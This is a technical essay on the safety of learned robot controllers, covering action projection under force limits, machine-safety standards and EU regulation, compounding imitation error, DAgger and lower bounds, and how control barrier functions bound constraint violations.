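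Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, put such a limit between a learned planner and a simulated robot arm. Fifteen times per second the planner proposes a movement of the arm's target. A lower-level controller turns the target into a force, much like a spring with a damper. Because the engineers know this controller's settings, they can compute the force W that an action a would produce on each axis:

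W = c + m·a

The force is ma + c, where a is the action, m depends on the stiffness, and c depends on the arm's current position, speed and previous command. To keep the force between −b and b, the action must lie between (−b − c)/m and (b − c)/m. If a proposed action falls outside this interval, closed-form action projection (CAP) moves it to the nearer end. With c = 1 N, m = 4 N and b = 2.4 N, the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.35, so a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.35. The calculation needs no optimizer and doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

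The stricter of the study's two force limits is 5 N. For peg insertion, the researchers reserve 0.784 N for the difference between the calculated force and the sensor reading, which leaves 4.216 N for commands. They also limit the approach speed. In calibration runs, impact force rose by 201.7 N for each additional meter per second, so they allow 2.0 N for impact, which permits a touchdown speed of about 9.9 mm/s.

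Their main measure, SSR, is the share of attempts that complete the task with every recorded force within the limit. On peg insertion at 5 N, with 640 attempts per method, they report:

| Method | Task completed | Completed within 5 N | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without projection | 99.1% | 0.6% | 10.60 N |
| Best method that limits average cost | 35.9% | 25.2% | 4.26 N |
| Planner with CAP | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.56 N |

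The middle row shows the weakness of limiting the average. The mean peak force is below 5 N, but about three in ten completed insertions exceeded the limit at some point. The planner with CAP averaged 97.6% on peg insertion and 92.4% on gear meshing across three separately trained versions.

The researchers then removed the approach-speed limit and kept the force limit:

| Task | Both limits | Speed limit removed | Retrained without it |
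|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 97.6% | 59.1% | 56.0% |
| Gear meshing | 93.1% | 35.9% | 31.4% |

The retrained peg controller still completed 99.2% of its insertions, but often with too much force. The force interval limits how hard the controller pushes, but a moving arm's momentum adds to the force when it hits something. As with the robot tool that was too fast to stop, limiting only the harmful quantity comes too late if the state that leads to harm, such as high speed, is unrestricted. A simpler safeguard in the study, which reduced the command once a force reading had crossed a threshold, also acted too late, and at least 632 of 640 attempts still exceeded 5 N.

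CAP also depends on accurate information about the arm. With the controller's nominal settings instead of the actual ones, compliance fell to 32.4% on peg insertion and 15.2% on gear meshing. Friction that has drifted since calibration would probably reduce compliance similarly.

The study can't show how much these violations matter, because the 5 N limit comes from the range of force penalties in an earlier benchmark, not from the force at which parts are damaged. The unprojected planner stays within a 5 N limit in 0.6% of attempts and within a 10 N limit in 44.7%, although its behavior is identical. SSR also treats forces of 5.1 N and 50 N alike. The planner without CAP may be usable for parts that can withstand 20 N, but it is useless for parts that crack at 6 N.

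The force signal is a larger concern because the simulation recorded a smoothed force only 15 times per second. DGUV's guide calls for at least 1,000 measurements per second when people may touch the robot, since contact signals contain frequencies of up to 100 Hz. A short spike at impact could fall between the study's samples or be smoothed away. The results are good evidence that CAP reduces sustained force in simulation, but they don't establish a peak force that would be safe for glass or fingers. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a physical arm.

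### Joint speed, position and distance from people

The same excess speed can be trivial in one part of a movement and serious in another. On an arm that reaches 1 m, an excess of 0.01 rad/s at the shoulder joint moves the tool 10 mm/s faster. In free space this has no practical effect. At touchdown in the simulated peg insertion, it would bring the tool to twice the permitted speed and add about 2 N to the impact force. A fixed tolerance on joint speed, such as 2% above the limit, does not account for this difference.

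Excess speed also increases braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. A tool that stops in 40 mm at 0.40 m/s needs 44.1 mm at 0.42 m/s. Again, whether the extra 4.1 mm matters depends on what is in front of the tool.

If the obstacle is a person, it may be moving too. Suppose someone walks toward the tool at 1.6 m/s while the tool approaches at 0.4 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.2 s to brake at 2 m/s². The person covers 480 mm in that time. The tool covers 40 mm before braking and another 40 mm while braking, so the robot must start to react when the person is at least 560 mm away. If the network brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead, the required distance rises to 579 mm. The same braking error that added 2 mm for a stationary fixture adds 19 mm here, mostly because the person keeps walking during the longer stop.

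ISO treats separation distance more strictly than contact force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, covers separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. The limits on contact force and pressure are in an informative annex, which is guidance. According to Robotiq, the limit for hands and fingers is still 140 N, and manufacturers treat the guidance as the industry benchmark.

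### Time steps that make some violation unavoidable

A digital controller can break a constraint even when its commands contain no imitation error. Puze Liu and three colleagues make this point in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article about ATACOM, their method for robots that learn by trial and error. ATACOM uses slack variables to turn each limit into an equation, so that the permitted states form a surface, and the robot may move only tangent to it. In continuous time, the robot would never leave the surface. But a digital controller holds each command for a moment, during which the robot moves in a straight line off the curved surface.

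On a circle of radius r, a tangential step of length d ends about d²/(2r) outside. With r = 0.5 m and a speed of 1 m/s, the effect is:

| Commands per second | Step length | Error per step | Drift after 1 s without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 mm | 0.1 mm | 10 mm |
| 1,000 | 1 mm | 0.001 mm | 1 mm |

Faster control reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining error accumulates. ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pulls the robot back in proportion to its distance from the surface. In simulated air hockey, with a planar robot and a seven-joint arm, the researchers report low violations at every time step. They conclude that the violation can be made arbitrarily small but not zero, and that this is "not a major issue" on real robots, which have noisy measurements and imperfect motors.

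Earlier in the same article, they write that robots must avoid constraint violations "at all costs" because these often lead to a major system failure. The two statements are compatible only if the constraint already includes a margin. Sensor noise alone doesn't excuse an additional error. If the sensors can be wrong by 0.5 mm, another 0.1 mm from the controller's time steps brings the total to 0.6 mm, which is harmless with a margin of 2 mm but harmful with a margin of 0.55 mm. With these numbers, a designer would gain more from a better sensor than from a faster controller, because the sensor causes most of the error.

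*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, takes the opposite position and requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. It argues that a single violation would be catastrophic in applications such as autonomous driving and healthcare, and it criticizes limits on expected cost because they permit rare disasters. The paper also disputes a common reason for leniency, that strict safety makes a robot perform worse. It proves that a controller can still learn to perform as well as the best controller that never fails if every command passes through a perfect safety filter, one that intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest safe set.

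A perfect filter requires that largest safe set, which engineers can rarely compute, and a probability of exactly zero is possible only if the disturbances have a known maximum. The theorem shows that safety need not reduce performance in principle, but an engineer with an imperfect filter may still have to trade one for the other.

The disagreement with the ATACOM researchers is smaller than it looks. Oh and colleagues define failure by the states that must never occur, such as a collision. Crossing a line 5 mm in front of a fixture is not a failure by this definition, so a designer can accept small excursions over the line while allowing no collisions. The positions conflict when the limit is set where harm begins, as it nearly is for the vial, and in that case the stricter view is right.

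### Product tolerances and safety functions

Factories treat product tolerances and safety limits differently. A product tolerance is how far a workpiece or process may deviate from its target. If a drawing allows a hole to be 0.2 mm off center and a robot drills it 0.25 mm off, the factory reworks or scraps the part. The owner bears the cost and can decide that one bad part in 1,000 is acceptable. A safety function protects people, for example by stopping the robot when a force exceeds its limit. If it fails, the risk of injury rises immediately, and no savings on scrap can offset that risk.

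The same quantity can have both a product tolerance and a safety limit. A robot's contact force may have a product tolerance of 50 N because the part scratches at 60 N, while a separate safety function stops the robot at 140 N in case it traps a hand. A learned controller that reaches 51 N exceeds the product tolerance but does not trigger the safety function.

When engineers measure contact forces, DGUV's guide requires them to ignore every limit on force or speed that is not itself a safety function, either by switching it off or by assuming the worst case. They therefore cannot count a network as protection for the hand, even if it keeps the force below 50 N in every test, unless it meets the requirements for safety functions.

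Those requirements come from ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) summarizes what designers must specify for each safety function. The list includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, the time allowed for that reaction, and a performance level. The level corresponds to an average frequency of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the machine without the protection. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, explains the lowest level, a, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range for the highest, e. The full scale is:

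| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

DGUV's guide for collaborative robots requires level d and category 3, an architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a class of robots with reduced requirements, usually level b. Most industrial robots fall outside this class.

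At level d, the safety functions of 10,000 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year will fail dangerously between 4 and 40 times a year in total. Most of these failures injure nobody, since a person must also be in the way at that moment. Machine safety practice thus accepts a small probability of losing the protection, which Oh and colleagues' requirement of exactly zero would not allow.

A typical learned controller fails far more often than these rates allow. Gripper B exceeded its limit by 200 N once in 1,000 cycles, which at 300 cycles an hour is 0.3 times per hour, or 300,000 times the maximum for level d. Tests alone can hardly demonstrate a rate as low as that maximum. The comparison is also imperfect, because designers calculate the frequency in ISO 13849-1 largely from the lifetimes of components and the share of faults that self-tests detect. A network that brakes too weakly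 in a certain state does so whenever that state recurs, without any component having worn out. The standard would therefore treat the error as a systematic fault, which designers must prevent through their development process. The standard lists detailed measures for software, but DGUV points out that it has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

### What the European rules require

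The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, which is compatible with the argument for tolerating small violations. It requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, but it allows harmless errors, such as a robot missing its target by 2 mm when nobody can be hurt as a result.

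The regulation has stricter rules for "self-evolving behaviour". Safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to ensure safety functions need an outside assessment, as do systems of this kind built into a machine. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may later change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Control systems with self-evolving behavior must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow correction at any time. For software-based safety systems, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce these data for a year.

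Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't explicitly define "self-evolving" in technical terms, and warns that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. It may include a network whose training ended before the machine left the factory, even though such a network doesn't evolve in the everyday sense. A manufacturer who lets a learned controller perform a safety function should therefore plan for an outside assessment. If a conventional force limiter performs the safety function and the network only carries out the task, the network doesn't fall under the two entries on the list.

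Until an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a machine with a learned safety function was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization for occupational risk, explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for such systems. The European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to it, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act until the machinery rules have their own for such systems. The amendment did not change the January 2027 date, and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment gives the same date.

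## How imitation error is measured and how it grows over time

To tolerate small violations, engineers need to know how large a violation can get. For a learned controller, this depends on how far its commands are from the expert's. A network's error can be measured in several ways, but training produces averages over recorded states, which can be tiny even for a controller that crashes.

### Four measures of the same error

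As before, e(x) is the expert's command minus the network's in state x. The measures differ in which states they include:

| Measure | Formula | States included |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | (1/N) Σ ‖e(x_i)‖² | The N recorded states |
| Error on the expert's states | E‖e(x)‖², with x from the expert's runs | Those the expert reaches, weighted by frequency |
| Error on the learned controller's states | E‖e(x)‖², with x from the network's runs | Those the network reaches, weighted by frequency |
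| Largest error | sup ‖e(x)‖ over a region | All states in the region |

A network can have a low training error because it has memorized the recording, so engineers test it on expert runs held back from training. This test estimates its average error on the states the expert visits. Once the network runs the machine, its own commands determine which states come next, and those states may be unlike any in the recording. A uniform error bound is a number that the error does not exceed anywhere in a given region of states. If that region contains every state the machine can reach, the bound also limits the average error, both on the expert's states and on those the network reaches, but a small average error does not rule out a large error at some state.

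Two networks with the same mean error can violate a constraint by very different amounts, as the robot tool from earlier shows. Suppose that one network brakes half as hard as the expert in the 0.1% of recorded states where the reserve h is below 1 mm, and that its error is 0.01 m/s² everywhere else. At 0.4 m/s, its error in those states is about 1 m/s², so its mean error is about 0.011 m/s². When h falls below 1 mm, the tool is 46 mm from the fixture but needs about 80 mm to stop, so it hits the fixture at 0.26 m/s. With a second network that brakes 0.011 m/s² too weakly everywhere, the mean error is the same, but the tool stops 0.2 mm past the line.

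The gap between average and largest error also appears in real networks. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trained a network to imitate a linear MPC on 100,000 random states. Its mean squared error was 0.000624, or a typical error of 0.025, but its largest error was 0.399, 16 times as much. Training with the study's own loss function lowered the mean squared error to 0.000529 but the largest error only to 0.398.

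A low average error doesn't guarantee success in operation either. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), a network replaced an MPC that was too slow for the tool's 1 ms control cycle. The network's mean error in motor torque was 0.093%, and it succeeded on 97.99% of 35,000 simulated test trajectories, failing on about 700.

### Experts whose command jumps

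For some experts, no amount of training can make the largest error small. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s toward a round pillar, and y is its sideways offset from the line through the pillar's center. The expert goes around the nearer side by commanding a sideways speed of +0.5 m/s when y is positive and −0.5 m/s when y is negative, so its command jumps by 1 m/s at y = 0.

Any continuous network must err by at least half the jump near it. Let the expert's command approach u₋ on one side of the jump and u₊ on the other, and let n be the network's command at the jump itself. The proof takes two lines:

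1. By continuity, the network's error approaches ‖u₋ − n‖ on one side and ‖u₊ − n‖ on the other.
2. By the triangle inequality, ‖u₊ − u₋‖ ≤ ‖u₊ − n‖ + ‖n − u₋‖, so at least one of the two errors is half the jump or more.

For the pillar, the largest error is at least 0.5 m/s. A network whose largest error is exactly 0.5 m/s commands no sideways speed at y = 0 and drives straight into the pillar.

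The average error also hides this problem. Suppose the network's command rises by 100 m/s per meter of offset and matches the expert's at offsets of 5 mm or more. If the recorded offsets are spread evenly over 2 m, the mean error is 0.00125 m/s, 1/400 of the largest error. A network this steep is fairly safe in practice, because a robot that starts 1 mm off the line reaches full sideways speed in only 0.016 s. With a slope of 2 instead of 100, the same robot takes 2.8 s and drives 2.8 m toward the pillar in that time.

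Even the steep network fails when the robot starts at exactly y = 0. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that a path on the left of an obstacle cannot be deformed into one on the right without crossing the obstacle. Under a smooth controller, the robot's path changes continuously with its starting point. So if some starting points lead left and others lead right, there is at least one starting point between them from which the robot hits the pillar or never gets past it.

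In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018), the best path for a simulated quadcopter switched from above a spherical obstacle to below it as the starting height changed. A single network predicted a path that violated the obstacle constraint. A mixture of several networks could detect the switch and violated the constraint much less, but it still grazed the obstacle. The paper recommends modeling the obstacle as larger than it is or adding separate collision avoidance. *Memory Clustering using Persistent Homology for Multimodality- and Discontinuity-Sensitive Learning* (2020) describes the general problem as similar tasks having vastly different best solutions, which violates the assumption in function approximation that the map from task to solution is continuous.

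A tie between two good commands causes a related problem that is easier to fix. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses an example in which the next state is x² − u², so the commands u = x and u = −x both bring the system to zero. The solver started from random guesses, so it returned u = x in some training examples and u = −x in others. Squared loss is smallest at their average, u = 0, which makes the next state x². Collecting more data of this kind does not change the average. The trained network deviated considerably from both good commands, although it was large enough to represent either. If the solver always started from the guess u = x, the expert would be continuous and the network could copy it. Similarly, an expert that always passes the pillar on the left would remove the jump for robots well in front of it, but a robot already beside the pillar's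 right edge would still have to pass on the right.

A safety filter's command can also jump. The filter for the robot tool has a continuous command, but a filter with a longer planning horizon may face two separate sets of safe commands, such as left and right, and the nearest safe command then switches from one set to the other. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, considered a filter built on Wabersich and Zeilinger's barrier function. They judged its policy unsuitable for a network to approximate because it is generally not continuous. They instead approximated the barrier value (the least total slack), which is continuous. Where left and right are equally good, the two plans have the same value but different commands.

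### How one error leads to the next

The other difficulty is time. Let d_t be the distance after t steps between the learned controller's path and the expert's, and suppose that each step's error adds 1 mm:

d_{t+1} = a·d_t + 1, with d₀ = 0

The factor a is the share of an existing deviation that survives a step. For a ≠ 1 the solution is d_t = (1 − a^t)/(1 − a), which gives:

| Factor a | After 10 steps (mm) | After 50 steps (mm) | After 100 steps (mm) |
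|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.95 | just under 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 |

With a = 0.9, the deviation stays below 10 mm however long the system runs. With a = 1.05, a similar system is more than 2.6 m off course after 100 steps. If each step's error added only 0.01 mm, the deviation would stay below 0.1 mm in the first system and reach about 26 mm after 100 steps in the second.

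Which controller determines a? Suppose the dynamics are x_{t+1} = A·x_t + u_t. Write x̂ for the network's path, x* for the expert's, and d = x̂ − x*. We can split the next deviation in two ways, and both are exact:

d_{t+1} = [A·d_t + k(x̂_t) − k(x*_t)] − e(x̂_t)

d_{t+1} = [A·d_t + k_θ(x̂_t) − k_θ(x*_t)] − e(x*_t)

In the upper line, the expert's feedback acts on the deviation, and a good expert shrinks it. However, the error term is the network's error in the states the network itself visits, which behavior cloning does not measure. In the lower line, the error term is the one that behavior cloning makes small, but the feedback comes from the network, and training does not force it to shrink deviations. Behavior cloning therefore controls the added error but not the factor a.

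On a real machine, a varies. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studied how errors develop in robot controllers that output several commands at once. The growth rate depended strongly on the state and on how long the researchers followed the error. When the controllers replanned often, errors no longer clearly grew, but they rarely shrank reliably. The study concludes that engineers should train recovery explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from ordinary imitation.

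### Ross and Bagnell's bound and DAgger

Researchers call this growth compounding error. The standard early analysis comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that in the expert's states the network picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, and that each of the T steps in a run costs between 0 and 1. The expected total cost then satisfies

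cost of network ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because a mistake can happen at any step, and a second because the network may then be in unfamiliar states and do badly for the rest of the run. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which this quadratic growth occurs. The learner trains with the correct previous output as its input, but when tested it must use its own previous output. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.1% in training leads to about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

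Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data in the states that the learned controller reaches:

1. Run the expert, record its states and commands, and train a network on them.
2. Run the network, possibly letting the expert choose some of the commands, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have commanded in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train a new network on the whole set.
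5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the network that does best in validation.

If the network's error rate on the states it visits is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. With u = 5 and the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 0.5. If the expert cannot recover from a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears. DAgger also can't do better than the best network of the chosen kind does on the collected data.

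*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error. In *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions*, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2020) applied a version of it to a CBF expert that steered a simulated boat around five round obstacles in wind and currents. They did not prove that the resulting network is safe from every starting state. A quadratic program is a convenient expert because it can compute a control input in any state where it has a solution. Collecting the data on a physical machine is risky because a partly trained network controls the machine some of the time.

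DAgger lowers the average error over the states the network itself reaches, but this does not limit the largest error. The same problem arises in a proof about plasma control in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026). In that proof, training on the learner's own states reduces the growth of errors from exponential to polynomial. However, the training loss limits only the average error over space, while the plasma's behavior depends on the largest error. The theorem also assumes that the control field has a Lipschitz constant.

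The T²ε bound has a more basic problem for machines with continuous commands, because it counts every difference from the expert as a full mistake. If the expert brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the network at 1.4999, that counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a function to within 1/n after n examples and still almost never match it exactly. With ε = 1, the bound allows an extra cost of T², which is more than the total cost of any run.

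Rounding commands to a fixed grid makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the errors from limited data and from rounding add together, and that in general both unavoidably grow in proportion to the length of the run.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small imitation errors can grow over time even when the machine and the expert are both stable. Their learner receives n recorded runs, each H steps long, of a deterministic and smooth expert. It is not given the dynamics, and it cannot query the expert or experiment on the machine.

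Their notion of stability is very strong. For any two starting states and any two input sequences, the paths must satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k)‖u_k − u′_k‖

where the sum runs over steps k up to t, C is at least 1, and ρ is below 1. In words, the system gradually forgets every disturbance. If two paths start together and their inputs differ by at most δ at each step, the paths never differ by more than Cδ/(1−ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 this is 10δ, as in the first row of the table above. Simchowitz and colleagues require this property of the machine without feedback and of the machine under the expert.

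Even so, there are families of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to a small value ε_n, while every "simple" learned controller has, for at least one member of the family, an expected extra cost in operation of at least

C₂ · min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

C₂ is a constant, L is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and M limits how sharply its command can curve. A simple controller is smooth, uses only the current state, and is either deterministic or adds noise that doesn't depend on the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. In a family where ε_n shrinks as 1/n, an engineer would need about 131 times as many demonstrations to cancel the growth over 100 steps. The result holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning from the same recordings.

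The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two parts, p and q, and two inputs. For one choice of the construction's parameter they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u₁ |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂ | 0.5q + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.375p | 0 |

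Both systems settle to zero with zero input. Each system's expert sets p to zero in one step and halves q at each step. Suppose p is zero throughout the demonstrations. Then q halves at each step in both systems, with u₁ = −0.375q and u₂ = 0. The learner can't determine from these demonstrations which system it has, and they contain no examples of how the expert responds to nonzero p.

Near zero, a smooth network that copies these commands outputs approximately u₁ = m·p − 0.375q, where the data do not determine m. In system 1, the next p is (1.25 + m)p, so p shrinks only if m is between −2.25 and −0.25. In system 2, the next p is (m − 0.9375)p, so p shrinks only if m is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges do not overlap, so every m makes at least one system unstable. The best compromise, m ≈ −0.156, makes the magnitude of p grow by about 9% per step in both systems. At that rate, a deviation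 of 0.001 reaches 0.088 after 50 steps.

System 1 shows why imitation can destabilize a system that is stable without input. Without input, a positive p pushes q down, and the lower q pulls p back. The expert's −0.375q term cancels this restraint, which is harmless because its −1.25p term replaces it. The network learns the −0.375q term from the demonstrations but not the −1.25p term, so it removes the restraint without replacing it.

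A learner could copy purely linear commands exactly, which would leave p at zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a separate region of states where the expert's command follows an unknown curved function, and half of the runs start there. The expert's command takes the system exactly to zero in one step, but the network's small error in estimating the curve leaves a small p, which then grows. A network could avoid this growth by departing from the expert's response to q, but it would then incur a loss of about 1/(ML²).

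If the machine is unstable without feedback, the growth factor rises to 2^H. No learner can avoid this growth using only the expert's recordings, even if it uses memory or randomness. The theorem requires a state with many variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

### Diffusion policies and action chunks

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of system 1, with slightly weaker instability. Each network learned from 8,192 expert runs. The researchers then ran it from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps and recorded how far the state strayed along p, where the expert stays at zero.

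With ordinary behavior cloning, the deviation in operation rose during training while the validation error fell. An engineer who watched only the validation error would have kept training a controller that was getting worse. Random inputs caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up, and random inputs eventually did better than all the learned controllers in the main comparison.

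More complex controllers deviated less than ordinary behavior cloning. One was a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a command and can therefore represent several possible commands for one state. Executing action chunks of four or eight commands reduced the deviation further. During a chunk, the controller doesn't respond to changes in the state, so its feedback cannot amplify a deviation, and the stable machine damps it.

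Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be hard, so we can infer little from the experiment about how often ordinary robots behave this way. The effect did occur, however, with standard networks and thousands of demonstrations.

### Ways around the lower bound

The theorem's result can fail to hold if even one of its conditions is removed. If the dynamics are known, a learner can consider only controllers that stabilize the actual system, although the search may be slow. The dynamics are known in much of the control engineering in the preceding sections, because an MPC or a CBF filter already contains a model. The engineer can also query an expert of this kind in states that the expert's own runs never reach. In the example above, one query with p different from zero would reveal which expert is being imitated.

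Wider demonstrations have a similar effect. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in all directions, the performance gap between plain behavior cloning and the expert grows only in proportion to H. This holds even if the machine is unstable without feedback, as long as the expert stabilizes it and the controllers are smooth.

Richer controllers can also avoid this error growth. One example is a system with next state ±1.5x + u, where the sign is unknown to the learner. A controller that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x applies the wrong input at most once, which triples the deviation before the next step removes it. A controller with memory can instead infer the sign from the previous step. Neither strategy works in general for unstable systems with many variables.

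Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove guarantees for two common practices. If the robot without feedback and the controller's internal model are both stable, sufficiently long action chunks keep the squared path error within a constant factor of the squared error on the expert's states, regardless of the length of the run. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The robot must execute each chunk without using new observations, not just predict it.

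For machines that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's commands in half of the demonstrations and record the commands that the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off its usual path, so the recording shows how the expert recovers. If the expert and the dynamics are smooth, the path error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues point out that MPC does not always satisfy this smoothness assumption.

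The experiments confirm that executing commands in chunks and adding noise to the demonstrations suit different machines. Slightly longer chunks greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task, where a low-level controller kept the arm stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunks made performance much worse, while noise in the demonstrations helped. Chunks are also awkward for a safety controller, because a robot tool moving at 0.4 m/s would travel 32 mm during eight 10 ms commands before the controller measured the gap again.

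### Why this does not contradict the safety theorems

Other theorems show that a network with a small enough error keeps a system safe. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026), for example, proves that states and inputs stay within their limits if the error never exceeds a fixed bound. In 100 simulated runs by Alsmeier and colleagues, the error stayed below the allowed value and the system violated no constraints. However, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability, as the example with p and q illustrates.

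The safety theorems assume a uniform error bound in every state that matters, including those the network reaches through its own mistakes. The lower bound, however, concerns networks whose error is small in the expert's states but may be large in nearby states. In the example, the compromise network's u₁ has no error when p is zero. At any other p, its error is about 1.09 times p, slightly larger than the deviation u₁ should correct.

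Simchowitz and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work about a tube of radius r around the expert's path. If the network's error is at most r(1−ρ)/C everywhere in the tube, the network's path never leaves it. The proof is by induction. As long as the system has stayed in the tube, all of its errors so far are within the bound, and the stability of the expert's loop keeps the next state in the tube. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the bound on the error is 0.05 for a tube of radius 1.

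In the same example, such a bound limits how far deviations can grow. Suppose a network copies system 1's expert to within 0.001 in every state of the tube. The network may still amplify deviations smaller than 0.001, because an error of that size can cancel the expert's correction. But the expert would set the next p to zero, so the network sets it to at most 0.001, and the deviation grows no further.

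The condition can be impossible to meet if the expert's commands are discontinuous. If the tube contains the line where the robot must choose a side of the pillar, a continuous network has an error of at least 0.5 m/s somewhere in the tube. More training data cannot lower this minimum, so the engineer has to change the expert, let the network switch between commands, or keep the robot away from that line.

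## How far an error can push a system outside its safe set

A uniform error bound limits how wrong the network's commands can be. A safety engineer also needs to know how far those commands can push the system outside its safe set, which depends on how strongly the expert pushes the system back when it is near the boundary.

Another example is a tool that, unlike the earlier one, takes speeds as commands. When the tool is x mm from a fixture, the expert limits its approach speed to 2x mm/s, which is 20 mm/s at 10 mm and 2 mm/s at 1 mm. If the tool pressed past the fixture's surface, x would be negative and the same rule would make the tool back out.

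Suppose the network's command differs from the expert's by at most 1 mm/s. The distance then obeys

dx/dt ≥ −2x − 1

At the surface, the tool may still be moving forward at 1 mm/s. At x = −0.5, the expert backs the tool out at 1 mm/s or more, which cancels even the largest error, so the tool overshoots the surface by at most 0.5 mm.

An expert that stops the tool 0.5 mm before the fixture removes the overshoot. At a distance of x mm from the fixture, the expert limits the approach speed to 2(x − 0.5) mm/s. The network exceeds this limit by at most 1 mm/s, so the tool approaches at no more than 2(x − 0.5) + 1 = 2x mm/s. This is the original speed limit, under which the tool never passes the fixture. Constraint tightening in model predictive control (MPC) uses the same idea.

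With a rule of λx, where λ sets how strongly the system is pushed back toward safety, and an error of at most δ, the same steps give an overshoot of at most δ/λ. With λ = 10 per second, the tool would overshoot by at most 0.1 mm, but it could approach at 100 mm/s from 10 mm away.

For other systems, let G(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x), which is how much one unit of command changes dh/dt, where h is the barrier function. An error of size δ in the command lowers dh/dt by at most ‖G‖δ. If the expert satisfies the CBF condition with α(h) = λh and ‖G‖ never exceeds M, then h never falls below −Mδ/λ.

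### Input-to-state safety

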